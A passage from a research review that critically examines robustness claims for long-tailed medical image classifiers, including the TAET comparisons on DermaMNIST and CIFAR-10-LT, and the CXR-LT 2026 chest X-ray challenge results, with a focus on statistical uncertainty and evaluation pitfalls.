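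The MONICA benchmark provides better evidence, though only for unaltered images. With ordinary training, recall on DermaMNIST's two smallest classes, vascular lesions and dermatofibroma, was about 18 points lower than on the four medium classes, which include melanoma. With balanced softmax, it was about 9 points higher, and it was also higher with three of the other six rebalancing methods. This suggests that the two smallest classes were weak mainly because they were rare, while the medium classes were harder to tell apart. However, the two smallest classes had only about 50 test images between them.

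Results for the small transformer LiteMed-ViT also suggest that melanoma is hard to classify. Even after the correction for class frequency, the model's recall was 24 points lower on melanoma than on nevi. Its recall on dermatofibroma was lower still, possibly because that class is rare and also looks like other classes.

The wrong labels a model gives melanoma images don't show whether the class is weak because it is rare or because it is hard. On balanced data, attacked images are mostly misclassified into similar classes, while on long-tailed data they tend to be misclassified into head classes, a pattern that CGRm is meant to correct. In HAM10000, nevus is both the head class and the class that melanoma most resembles.

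Rarity and difficulty are also hard to separate in X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list rarity, wrong labels, subtle signs and misleading correlations as possible reasons why a model fails on a subgroup. But they chose hip fractures as an example that combines rarity with subtle signs, so the result can't show which one mattered. In the study by Holste and colleagues, many of the chest X-rays most affected by pruning showed rare diseases. Radiologists agreed fully with the labels on 55% of these images and 57.5% of the others, so the affected images were not clearly harder for people. But with only 120 images in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

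*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) argues that the tail is not uniform and that class imbalance alone does not identify the patients a model misses. On one chest X-ray collection, a loss designed for imbalanced labels improved the average result on tail findings but changed which sex had the most missed cases. That collection's test set had only 3 to 19 positive images per tail finding, so its results for individual findings are imprecise. On another collection, class-level corrections barely reduced missed cases in the tail or in the worst-off group.

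### Thinning out one class at a time

An experiment on medical images could separate the effects of rarity and resemblance by removing training images from a larger class. DermaMNIST has about 780 training images of melanoma. Researchers could train networks with 780, 300 and 80 of them, leave the other six classes unchanged, and measure melanoma recall on clean and attacked images. They could repeat this for every other class with enough images. At 80 images, each class would be as rare as dermatofibroma, so any remaining differences in recall would have to come from the images themselves.

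Two additions would help identify the cause. Correcting the scores for class frequency would show how much of the drop came from the class's smaller share of the training data, and the rest would reflect the lack of images. Removing nevi from training and testing, much as Lee and colleagues replaced the classes neighbouring cat, would show how much of melanoma's weakness comes from its resemblance to nevi.

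This design also avoids much of the usual noise, because researchers would remove images only from the training set. Melanoma would still have about 220 test images, which gives a standard error of about three points, compared with ten for dermatofibroma, which has only 23 test images. Researchers would still have to repeat each run with different random selections of 80 melanomas, since a few unusual images could make a large difference in such a small sample.

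## Are the reported gains real?

The papers that introduced RoBal, AT-BSL, TAET, RobustLT and CGRm each report that the new method beats the older ones. For TAET, Wang and colleagues report balanced robustness 5.3 points higher than AT-BSL's on CIFAR-10-LT and 0.7 points higher on DermaMNIST. These leads can be misleading if the attack was too weak to find the new method's errors, if the researchers trained the older method badly, or if the test set was too small to distinguish the two methods. TAET is a good method to check because its paper includes a medical dataset and researchers retrained it for two later papers.

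### How rescaling weakens PGD

PGD alters an image in the direction that raises the loss, so it depends on the gradient. Let $f$ be the image's feature vector in the network's last layer, $W_i$ the weight vector of class $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the network gives to class $i$. For an image of class $y$, Wu and colleagues write the gradient with respect to the features as

$$\nabla_{f}\,\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,(W_i - W_y).$$

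Each term pulls the features away from the true class and towards a wrong class $i$, with strength $p_i$. The attack therefore concentrates on the wrong classes to which the network assigns the highest probability, which are usually the easiest to reach.

If a developer multiplies all the network's scores by the same positive number, every prediction stays the same and the classifier is as robust as before, as with the temperature in the GF-Score. But the probabilities change, which can make PGD fail in two ways.

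Multiplying a network's scores by a large number can make the gradient vanish. If the melanoma score leads the nevus score by 5 on a melanoma image, the probability of nevus is about 0.7%. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the lead to 500 and lowers that probability to about $10^{-217}$. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, can't hold a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. PGD can follow a tiny gradient because it uses only the sign, but zero has no sign, so PGD stops changing the image. Wu and colleagues found these zero gradients on images that the network had classified correctly, which are the only ones an attacker needs to change.

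If the developer multiplies the scores by a very small number, PGD no longer favours the most likely wrong class. Suppose the network gives a melanoma image 60% for melanoma, 35% for nevus and 5% for vascular lesion. PGD pulls the image towards nevus seven times as strongly as towards vascular lesion. After the developer divides the scores by 100, all three probabilities are close to 33%, and the two pulls are about equal. With $C$ classes, the gradient's direction approaches that of $\bar W - W_y$, where $\bar W$ is the average weight vector. This direction is the same for every image of the class and at every step of the attack, so the later steps add little.

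Wu and colleagues rescaled one network's last layer by different powers of ten. PGD did the most damage near the original scale, and the network looked more robust at larger and smaller scales. AutoAttack gave the same result at every scale. Some of its attacks use a loss made of ratios of score differences, so a common scaling factor cancels out, and another attack uses no gradients.

Several methods for long-tailed data change the scale of the scores as a side effect. The table shows, in percent, some of Wu and colleagues' results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50.

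| Addition to adversarial training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33 | 29.30 | 28.15 |
| Balanced softmax | 74.46 | 32.45 | 30.55 |
| Class-balanced reweighting | 64.33 | 34.53 | 29.01 |
| Last-layer weights normalised after training | 72.70 | 36.57 | 29.77 |
| Last-layer weights rescaled by class size after training | 73.84 | 39.05 | 28.23 |

Rescaling by class size divides each class's weights by a power of its number of training images. It seems to add almost 10 points of robustness under PGD and to beat balanced softmax easily, but under AutoAttack it adds only 0.08 points and is 2.3 points worse than balanced softmax. The gain on clean images is real, because scaling each class differently changes the model's predictions.

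RoBal's angle-only last layer has a similar effect. When Yue and colleagues added it to AT-BSL, robust accuracy rose from 31.91% to 34.73% under PGD but fell from 29.48% to 28.43% under AutoAttack. The complete RoBal beat AT-BSL by four points under PGD but matched it under AutoAttack. A comparison that relies on PGD is therefore likely to overstate RoBal's robustness.

A tester who has only PGD could multiply all the classifier's scores by a positive number, run the attack, repeat this with several different numbers, and keep the lowest accuracy. This scaling never changes the classifier's answers.

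### TAET's results under the CW attack

Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack and several weaker attacks. One of the weaker ones was the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. The table gives balanced accuracy on clean images and balanced robustness under three attacks, in percent, for four of the 11 methods they compared on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10.

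| Method | Clean | PGD (20 steps) | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-BSL | 72.74 | 26.86 | 15.67 | 25.26 |
| RoBal | 73.18 | 27.12 | 13.44 | 24.13 |
| MART | 58.33 | 30.10 | 48.12 | 26.04 |
| TAET | 74.67 | 35.15 | 57.59 | 30.57 |

TAET's lead over AT-BSL is 42 points under CW and 5.3 under AutoAttack. The CW figures are hard to believe for either method.

AutoAttack should normally give the lowest accuracy in each row, because it counts an image as safe only if all its attacks fail. CW isn't one of those attacks, so it could succeed on a few images where AutoAttack fails. For AT-BSL, though, accuracy is nearly 10 points lower under CW than under AutoAttack, and six of the 11 methods show the same reversed order. When Yue and colleagues tested AT-BSL at the same imbalance ratio, they found the usual order, with 40.77% accuracy under CW and 39.12% under AutoAttack.

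The CW attack used to test TAET seems far too weak. With each class weighted equally, the model classified at least 22% of the images correctly under CW but incorrectly under a 20-step PGD attack.

If CW kept to the budget of 8/255, AT-BSL's true robustness is at most 15.67%. AutoAttack must then have missed a large number of successful attacks, and its figure for TAET would be unreliable too. If CW used larger changes, its results don't belong in the same comparison. The paper's description of the attack points to larger changes. CW minimises

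$$\|\delta\|_2 + c\,h(x+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$ and $h$ falls as the network comes to prefer the wrong class. The only stated limit is that the pixel values stay valid. How much damage such an attack does depends on the constant $c$ and on the scale of the network's scores, so the same settings can be harsh on one network and mild on another.

On DermaMNIST, a network trained with TRADES had a balanced accuracy of 18.89% on unaltered images and 31.18% after the CW attack. An attack can accidentally correct a wrong answer, but a sound test counts an image as a failure if the network already got it wrong without the attack. In such a test, accuracy can't rise under attack. These CW figures therefore don't measure robustness, and TAET's 42-point lead should be disregarded.

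The AutoAttack figures look more plausible, but they are also inconsistent. When Wang and colleagues varied the step size of the training attack, TAET scored 31.17%, 31.05% and 37.74% under AutoAttack. The last figure is higher than the same network's 36.20% under PGD and is probably a misprint, although they cite it as an improvement. They also report TAET's ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack at an imbalance ratio of 10 as both 39.24% and 37.10%, with the same clean accuracy each time. This 2.14-point gap is three times TAET's lead on DermaMNIST.

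### What happened when others retrained TAET

TAET's lead of 5.3 points over AT-BSL under AutoAttack would still matter if other researchers could reproduce it. Zhao and colleagues, who developed CGRm, and Zhang and colleagues, who developed RobustLT, each retrained AT-BSL, RoBal and TAET on CIFAR-10-LT. The next table compares their results with those from the TAET paper, in percent. In the two later papers, "tail" means the eight smallest of the ten classes.

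| Paper | Network | Imbalance ratio | Attack | Classes | AT-BSL | RoBal | TAET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAET | ResNet-18 | 10 | AutoAttack | All | 25.26 | 24.13 | 30.57 |
| CGRm | ResNet-18 | 50 | PGD | All | 31.98 | 33.47 | 33.32 |
| CGRm | ResNet-18 | 50 | PGD | Tail | 22.75 | 26.71 | 26.12 |
| RobustLT | WRN-28-10 | 50 | AutoAttack | All | 34.57 | 28.92 | 27.88 |
| RobustLT | WRN-28-10 | 10 | PGD | All | 46.42 | 39.81 | 42.37 |
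| RobustLT | WRN-28-10 | 10 | PGD | Tail | 39.86 | 30.26 | 37.55 |
| RobustLT | WRN-28-10 | 100 | PGD | Tail | 26.39 | 18.45 | 20.28 |

TAET is clearly ahead in its own paper, level with RoBal in the CGRm paper, and well behind AT-BSL in the RobustLT paper. The papers use different networks (WRN-28-10 is much larger than ResNet-18), imbalance ratios and attacks, so these are not exact replications.

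Zhao and colleagues also repeated their comparison on two other networks, and RoBal was again about half a point ahead of TAET on the tail classes. PGD tends to overstate RoBal's robustness, so TAET may compare somewhat better with RoBal than these results suggest. Their AutoAttack results can't confirm this because they include RoBal and AT-BSL but not TAET. Their tables also report 26.86% robust accuracy under PGD and 28.90% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training on a wide ResNet, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. The two figures may come from different trained networks.

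Data augmentation probably explains much of AT-BSL's strong performance in the RobustLT paper. Zhang and colleagues kept each method's original training recipe, which for AT-BSL on this network includes AutoAugment, a set of random image changes such as rotations and colour shifts. Yue and colleagues had measured the effect of AutoAugment on a similar network, WRN-34-10, where AT-BSL's accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training was 26.45% without it and 35.11% with it. This 8.7-point gain is larger than AT-BSL's 6.7-point lead over TAET in the RobustLT paper. None of the three papers reports a comparison in which TAET also uses AutoAugment.

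Zhao and colleagues probably trained AT-BSL without AutoAugment. Their AT-BSL scored 30.64% under PGD on a wide ResNet, closer to Yue and colleagues' final result without AutoAugment (27.23%) than with it (38.06%). So TAET seems to beat AT-BSL when AT-BSL trains without augmentation. In the CGRm paper, TAET led on the tail classes by 3.4 points with ResNet-18 and by about six with the wide ResNet.

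### Weak baselines

The AT-BSL result in the TAET paper is surprisingly low. At an imbalance ratio of 10, Yue and colleagues got 39.12% accuracy under AutoAttack using AT-BSL with an unaugmented ResNet-18. That is almost 14 points higher than Wang and colleagues reported for AT-BSL in the TAET paper, and well above the 30.57% they reported for TAET. Both groups trained for 100 epochs with the same batch size, learning rates and training attack.

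Part of the difference comes from when they tested the network, because AT-BSL's robustness declines late in training. Yue and colleagues saved the network at its most robust point and tested that version, while Wang and colleagues tested every method at the end. (Choosing the best point by looking at test images would make a result slightly too high, so a validation set is the proper place to choose it.) Yue and colleagues give both versions for an imbalance ratio of 50:

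| AT-BSL, ResNet-18, imbalance ratio 50 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, best point | 68.89 | 31.78 |
| Yue and colleagues, end of training | 67.63 | 26.97 |
| Wang and colleagues, end of training | 58.23 | 19.79 |

The late decline explains about five of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows, leaving seven unexplained. Clean accuracy also differs by more than nine points at the end of training, so a difference in the attacks can't be the whole reason. At this imbalance ratio, TAET scored 25.30%, slightly less than Yue and colleagues' AT-BSL at the end of training.

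Wang and colleagues also seem to have removed images from the test set as well as the training set. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when every class has the same number of test images, but they report an accuracy of 77.74% and a balanced accuracy of 72.74% for the same AT-BSL network. Most of their per-class results fit a test set whose five smallest classes range from 278 dog images down to 100 truck images. If so, TAET's 27% accuracy on trucks under PGD is only eight images better than AT-BSL's 19%. TAET was ahead on all five classes, so chance in which images were tested is unlikely to explain its whole lead, but it may well explain the lead on a single class.

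RoBal has also been used as a weak baseline. In Yue and colleagues' main comparison, RoBal with its original settings had 29.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 31.78% for AT-BSL. When they tuned RoBal's settings as they had tuned AT-BSL's, its accuracy rose to 31.61%, almost matching AT-BSL. Batch size alone can affect accuracy more than the choice between these methods. AT-BSL's accuracy was 32.67% with batches of 64 images and 28.15% with batches of 512.

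The training procedure described in a paper sometimes differs from the one that produced its results. RoBal's paper describes a learning rate that drops by a factor of ten at two points late in training. Yue and colleagues found that the released code divides the rate by ten after every epoch from the 60th onwards, and by 100 after every epoch from the 75th, until it is about $10^{-26}$. At that rate the network hardly changes, so the code in effect stops training early and avoids robust overfitting. When they followed the paper's schedule, robustness fell after the first drop in the learning rate. Reimplementing RoBal from the paper would therefore give a weaker baseline than running the released code.

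Retraining the same method also gives different results. Zhang and colleagues drew three random long-tailed training sets and report the standard deviation over the three runs. Under AutoAttack, TAET scored 27.88 ± 0.86 and RoBal 28.92 ± 0.37. The difference of 1.04 points has a standard error of about 0.54, so three runs are too few to tell which method is better. AT-BSL's lead of 6.7 points is much larger than this variation. At an imbalance ratio of 100, TAET's clean accuracy varied even more, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Wang and colleagues report no measure of spread.

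### The 0.7-point lead on DermaMNIST

On DermaMNIST, Wang and colleagues report the following balanced accuracy and robustness, in percent.

| Method | Clean | PGD (20 steps) | PGD (100 steps) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 18.89 | 12.48 | 11.35 | 10.50 |
| AT-BSL | 48.55 | 27.85 | 26.72 | 21.04 |
| TAET | 48.42 | 29.26 | 28.79 | 21.74 |

A model that always predicts "nevus" would score 14.3%, and TRADES scores below that under every one of these attacks. TAET's lead over AT-BSL shrinks by about two thirds, from 2.07 points under the longer PGD attack to 0.70 under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

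AT-BSL would have more than closed the remaining 0.70-point gap if it had classified two more attacked dermatofibromas correctly. The test set has only 23 dermatofibromas, so each additional correct answer raises recall on that class by 4.3 points and balanced robustness by 0.62.

### Confidence intervals for a tail class

A confidence interval gives the range of true recalls that fit a test result reasonably well. For a class with $n$ test images and a measured recall of $\hat r$, the Wilson interval is

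$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It works better on small samples than the simpler formula $\hat r \pm z\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/n}$, which can give values below zero or above 100%. For 23 dermatofibromas the results are as follows.

| Correct answers | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
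|---|---|---|
| 5 of 23 | 21.7% | 9.7% to 41.9% |
| 10 of 23 | 43.5% | 25.6% to 63.2% |
| 20 of 23 | 87.0% | 67.9% to 95.5% |

If one method classified 5 dermatofibroma images correctly and another classified 10, the difference would not be statistically significant with two separate samples of 23 images, though most papers would report that recall had doubled. Even a classifier that got 20 of 23 right could still miss almost a third of all dermatofibromas.

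Shah and colleagues calculate the margins of error for their per-class scores with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes fewer assumptions than the Wilson interval but gives wider margins. For the recall on 23 images, the margin is ±28 points, compared with about ±19 for the Wilson interval when recall is near 50%.

These intervals may still be too narrow because they treat the 23 images as independent. HAM10000 averages about 1.3 images per lesion, and two photographs of the same lesion provide less information than photographs of two different lesions.

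The number of images needed for a margin of $h$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{z^2\,r(1-r)}{h^2}.$$

Estimating recall to within ±5 points takes 385 images if the true recall is 50%, about 262 if it is 21.7%, and about 175 if it is 87%. A tester who doesn't know the recall in advance would need to plan for 385, more than three times the 115 dermatofibromas in HAM10000. Testing on all 115 would give a margin of about ±9 points and leave none for training.

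The uncertainty carries over into balanced robustness, whose standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{C}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{r_c(1-r_c)}{n_c}}.$$

If every DermaMNIST class had a robustness of about 21%, the standard error of their average would be 2.0 points, giving TAET's 21.74% a margin of almost ±4 points. The margin would be smaller if the model failed completely on some classes and did well on others. Dermatofibromas and vascular lesions make up about 2.5% of the test images but contribute about 70% of the variance in this calculation, so adding thousands of nevi to the test set would hardly reduce the margin.

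The experiment gives reasonable evidence that both methods beat always giving the same answer, since 21% is more than three standard errors above 14.3%. It gives almost no evidence about which method is better.

### Test lesions that the network has already seen

More dermatofibromas would not correct the leakage in DermaMNIST. The 641 lesions that Abhishek and colleagues found in both the training and the test set account for at least 641 of the 2,005 test images, or 32%. The upper limit is 778 images, or 39%, which is how much the test set shrank in their repaired version, DermaMNIST-C. (Some of the lesions behind that figure may have appeared only in the validation and test sets.)

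Leakage on this scale can change a result considerably. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of new lesions and 90% of lesions it saw in training. If 35% of the test images show lesions it saw in training, its measured accuracy is $0.65 \times 70 + 0.35 \times 90 = 77\%$, seven points above its accuracy on new lesions. These two accuracies are invented, and the real inflation could be smaller or larger and could differ between classes.

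Wang and colleagues report an imbalance ratio of 58.66, which matches the original, leaky split. They trained and tested all their methods on the same images, so leakage does not automatically favour TAET. But leakage raises the scores of networks that memorise, and the methods may differ in how closely they fit the training images. AT-BSL's robust overfitting shows that a network can become more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones. If part of the test set closely resembles the training set, the test results will understate this decline. Leakage could help oversampling even more, since a network that sees each of 80 dermatofibromas dozens of times can easily memorise those particular lesions.

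Repairing the split widens the confidence intervals, because DermaMNIST-C may have only about 14 dermatofibromas left for testing. If a classifier gets 7 of 14 right, the confidence interval for its accuracy on that class runs from 27% to 73%.

### Repeated splits, pooled test sets and paired tests

Repeated splits make better use of the available images. A researcher can divide HAM10000 into five parts, keeping all photographs of a lesion in the same part, then train five networks, each on four parts, and test each on the remaining part. This tests each of the 115 dermatofibroma images on a network that was not trained on that lesion. For recall near 50%, the margin of error falls from about ±19 points to about ±9, but training takes five times as much computation, which is a serious burden for adversarial training.

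Adding more random splits of the same images soon stops helping. After 100 splits, the average recall would look very precise, but it would still be based on the same 115 photographs. The networks also share most of their training images, so their results aren't independent. Repeated splits can measure how much a result depends on the choice of training images, but not how the method would do on dermatofibromas that look different from those in the collection.

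Pooling test images from several collections adds new lesions. The ISIC-2019-LT test set in the MONICA benchmark has 100 images per class, which gives a margin of about ±10 points. Reaching 385 images for every class would probably take several collections. Skin collections overlap, so researchers have to search for duplicates before combining them. The ISIC 2019 contest images, for example, include HAM10000, so careless pooling could create a new leak. Pooled images also come from different cameras and clinics. If most of the added dermatofibromas come from one clinic, a low recall may be due to that clinic's photographs rather than the disease, so researchers should also report the results for each source separately.

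Paired tests get more out of a comparison without any new images. Two classifiers tested on the same images will both succeed on the easy ones and both fail on the hard ones. Only the images on which exactly one of them is right say anything about which is better. McNemar's test asks whether these images favour one classifier more than a series of coin tosses would. If six images all favour TAET, the two-sided probability of such a result by chance is

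$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = 3.1\%.$$

If two models disagree on five images and the same model is right on all five, chance alone would produce a split this one-sided 6.3% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. On 23 dermatofibromas, TAET would therefore need at least six more correct answers than AT-BSL, a lead of 26 points. Six would be enough only if TAET also got every image right that AT-BSL did.

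The same idea works for balanced robustness. Let $d_c$ be the share of images in class $c$ on which exactly one of the two classifiers is right. If they are equally good, the standard error of the difference between them is about

$$\frac{1}{C}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{d_c}{n_c}}.$$

If TAET and AT-BSL disagreed in this way on 10% of the images in every DermaMNIST class, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the margin ±3.0. A lead of 0.70 points would fall outside the margin only if they disagreed on no more than about 0.5% of the images, or about ten in the whole test set. Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to agree that closely. With 10% disagreement, even 385 test images in every class would leave a margin of ±1.2 points, too wide to confirm a lead of 0.70.

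Paired tests require each network's answer on each image, which balanced averages like those in the TAET paper don't include. Researchers could easily publish these answers, since a file for DermaMNIST would need only one line for each of its 2,005 test images. But a paired test compares two particular trained networks, and Zhang and colleagues' three runs show that retraining TAET can change its results by more than 0.70 points. To compare the methods themselves, researchers would have to train each one several times and pair the results image by image within every run.

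## Do results hold at new hospitals and for unseen diseases?

A classifier that reliably outperforms others on one dataset may still fail at another hospital, where the machines and patients are different. It will also eventually encounter cases of a disease it was not trained on. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste et al., 2025) cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, while its own benchmark labels 45. The CXR-LT challenges, a series of public competitions on long-tailed chest X-rays, have gradually added tests of both problems.

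### The challenges of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 and 2024 rounds both used MIMIC, the Boston collection. The 2023 round had 26 findings, and the top four teams scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.349 to 0.372. The 2024 round had 377,110 images and added 19 rare findings, and the best mAP fell to 0.281. The new findings caused the drop, since the top teams still scored 0.370 to 0.373 on the original 26. The 2024 winner averaged 0.567 on findings present in more than 10% of training images and 0.136 on those present in fewer than 1%.

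Two further tasks in 2024 used different labels. The best mAP was 0.526 on 406 hand-labelled cases and 0.129 on five findings left out of training. Neither round tested models on images from a different hospital, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation.

### The 2026 data

*Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of over 145,000 images from two sources. The training set has 142,928 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels derived from the original reports. The challenge's first task covers 30 known findings. The second covers six findings whose labels the teams never received: adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), bulla (an air pocket in the lung), goiter (an enlarged thyroid), infarction (dead lung tissue), osteopenia (thin bone) and scoliosis (a curved spine).

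| Test set | Source | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 known findings | PadChest | 1,400 |
| 6 unseen findings | PadChest | 305 |
| 6 unseen findings | NIH | 79 |

Radiologists checked all the test labels. For PadChest they reviewed findings taken from the reports, and for the NIH images they read the X-rays directly. All test images for the known findings come from PadChest, so although the challenge is described as multi-center, its best-known score is not evidence of how models perform at a new hospital.

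### Known findings

These are the top three teams on the known findings. Precision, recall and F1 are averages over the 30 findings.

| Team | mAP | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVMAIL x MIHL | 0.5854 | 0.9259 | 0.590 | 0.296 | 0.3518 |
| Cool Peace | 0.4827 | 0.9186 | 0.531 | 0.267 | 0.3162 |
| VIU | 0.4599 | 0.8827 | 0.439 | 0.505 | 0.4504 |

Five of the 30 findings account for 98% of the winner's 0.10 lead, according to the per-finding scores in the organisers' full paper, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*. These are hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), emphysema, pneumothorax, pneumoperitoneum (air in the abdomen) and subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin). On the other 25 findings, the top two teams averaged 0.542 and 0.539.

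The test set seems to contain very few examples of these five. When only one image shows a finding, the average precision for that finding is one divided by the image's rank. The top six teams scored 1.000, 0.013, 0.003, 0.167, 0.009 and 0.008 on hydropneumothorax. These scores fit a test set with a single hydropneumothorax image, which the winner ranked first, Cool Peace about 77th, and the fourth-placed team sixth (1/6 = 0.167). If so, one patient's X-ray accounts for $0.987/30 = 0.033$ of the winner's mAP lead over Cool Peace, almost a third of the total.

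The published confidence intervals, 0.540 to 0.621 for the winner and 0.473 to 0.543 for Cool Peace, don't reflect the chance that the winner would have missed a different patient's hydropneumothorax. The organisers calculated them by drawing 1,000 random samples from the test images, with repeats allowed. When a finding has only one positive image, that image is missing from about 37% of the samples, and the calculation then leaves the finding out of the average. The remaining samples all contain the same positive image, so the winner gets a perfect score for that finding each time.

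The paper concludes that performance consistently falls as findings get rarer. This holds for Cool Peace, which averaged 0.736 on common findings and 0.328 on those with a frequency below 0.1%. But the winner scored 0.734 on common findings, 0.468 on rare ones and 0.826 on very rare ones. With so few test images, it's hard to know whether the winner can reliably classify very rare findings or scored well by chance.

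Some of the near-chance results of the teams ranked seventh to tenth are more likely due to mistakes in the submitted files than to the difficulty of the task, which is how Dong and colleagues interpret them. Three of those teams scored between 0.530 and 0.535 on the development leaderboard, which the winning team reproduces in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026). They then scored about 0.058 on the final test, although both sets came from the same source and had a similar mix of findings.

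### Thresholds for rare findings

VIU ranked images less well than the top two teams but had the highest F1 because of the threshold. Average precision depends only on the order in which a model ranks the images, whereas F1 also depends on the score above which a finding counts as present, which the organisers set at 0.5. At that threshold, the winner found about 30% of the cases and VIU about half, though more of VIU's positive predictions were wrong.

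A threshold of 0.5 is very strict for a rare finding. Suppose 0.5% of patients have the finding, and an X-ray's appearance is 100 times as likely in a patient with it as in one without. The odds that this patient has it rise from 1:199 to 100:199, a probability of 33%. A model with accurate probabilities would output 0.33, and the threshold would mark the finding absent, although the patient is 67 times as likely as average to have it and most radiologists would want to see the image.

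The winning system also lowered the score of each abnormal finding by multiplying it by $(1-p_0)^{0.5}$, where $p_0$ is the system's predicted probability of "normal". With $p_0 = 0.75$, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.4 and drops below the threshold.

The usual remedy is to use validation images to choose a separate threshold for each finding. This works for common findings, but some rare ones have only one or two positive images, which is too few to set a threshold. For those, a hospital might do better to flag only as many of the highest-ranked X-rays as its radiologists can review.

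F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is close to meaningless for the unseen findings. Three teams with a chance-level AUROC of 0.50 tied at an F1 of 0.2303, well above the winner's 0.1183. Marking every finding as present on every image gives an F1 of $2n/(N+n)$ for a finding with $n$ positive images out of $N$, which averages to the same 0.2303 over the six findings in this test set.

### Unseen findings

The next table combines the two test sets for the unseen findings. The "random" column shows the share of images with the finding, which is roughly the average precision that random scores would get.

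| Finding | Images | Random | CVMAIL x MIHL | Cool Peace | Zuang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 273 | 0.711 | 0.878 | 0.737 | 0.606 |
| Bulla | 36 | 0.094 | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.253 |
| Goiter | 36 | 0.094 | 0.617 | 0.178 | 0.091 |
| Adenopathy | 25 | 0.065 | 0.305 | 0.419 | 0.291 |
| Osteopenia | 14 | 0.036 | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Infarction | 3 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Mean | | 0.168 | 0.432 | 0.311 | 0.223 |

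The winner's score of 0.4315 is far above chance, and its results on bulla and goiter are impressive for a model trained without labels for either. Its result on goiter accounts for 60% of its lead over Cool Peace.

The rise from 0.129 in 2024 to 0.4315 in 2026 overstates the progress, because the 2026 test was easier. The 2024 test used 78,946 X-rays from ordinary hospital patients, while the organisers selected the 2026 images so that each one shows at least one of the six findings. A model therefore only has to tell these findings apart. In a hospital, it would also have to pick out a goiter among thousands of X-rays that show none of the six, and its precision would be much lower.

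"Unseen" here also means only that the model was given no labels for the disease. The winner used WhyXrayCLIP, a model trained to match MIMIC X-rays with their written reports. The organisers of the 2024 round extracted labels for five of these six findings from MIMIC reports, so WhyXrayCLIP had probably processed many X-rays of scoliosis, for example, alongside text describing it. The test is useful for showing what a model can do without labels, but a disease that appears in no report would be much harder to identify.

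### A second hospital

All three teams had a higher mAP on the NIH images than on the PadChest images. The winner scored 0.514 on NIH and 0.436 on PadChest. The organisers sensibly do not conclude that a new hospital is easier, because the mix of findings differs so much. Scoliosis appears in 80% of the PadChest images and 35% of the NIH images, and bulla in 5% and 27%. AUROC, which does not depend on this mix, rose from 0.767 to 0.840 for the winner but fell from 0.647 to 0.629 for Cool Peace and from 0.560 to 0.525 for Zuang. None of these changes is reliable, because the NIH set has only three infarctions and one case of osteopenia.

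The organisers also suggest that the NIH set may contain unusually clear cases, since radiologists had to confirm each one. Their records make this doubtful. Two radiologists read the images independently and disagreed on 49 of the 79 that ended up in the test set, so a third had to decide.

The winning team used WhyXrayCLIP as it was, without training it on PadChest, so its score of 0.436 there also measures performance at a new hospital. This is probably better evidence of transfer than the NIH score, which comes from only 305 images.

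In a small test on known findings, the Cool Peace team, whose paper is also titled *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, applied its PadChest classifier to MIMIC images for the seven findings that the two collections share. The mAP was 0.196 on frontal views and 0.124 on side views, compared with 0.419 and 0.359 for all 30 findings on PadChest validation images. The change of findings may explain part of this drop, but the drop still gives some reason to doubt that a score of 0.48 or 0.59 would hold at a hospital in Boston.

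### Does pretraining on reports explain the winner's lead?

Dong and colleagues infer from the winner's success in both tasks that it relied on a model pretrained on images and text together. They think this supports the idea that matching X-rays with medical text improves generalisation.

The full challenge paper's abstract credits image-text models with improving results on known findings, but the winning team's own account doesn't support this. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* describes two separate systems. The one for known findings used ConvNeXtV2, an ordinary image classifier, starting from weights pretrained on MIMIC X-rays. The team then applied familiar rebalancing methods: a loss with class weights and margins, extra sampling of images with rare findings, and an average over two trained networks. The full challenge paper does list this system correctly.

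For the unseen findings, all three leading teams used models pretrained on X-rays and reports, so this can't be what separated first place from second. It probably does explain how they beat chance at all, because a model needs some way to connect the word "goiter" with an image. WhyXrayCLIP turns the X-ray into a vector $\hat v$ and each of $K$ short descriptions of finding $c$ into a vector $\hat t_{c,k}$. The winning team then calculated

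$$p_c = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle \hat v, \hat t_{c,k}\rangle\Big),$$

where the angle brackets measure the similarity of two vectors, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale such as 5, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. (A score of 0.5 means a similarity of zero, which is another reason why F1 at that threshold is arbitrary.)

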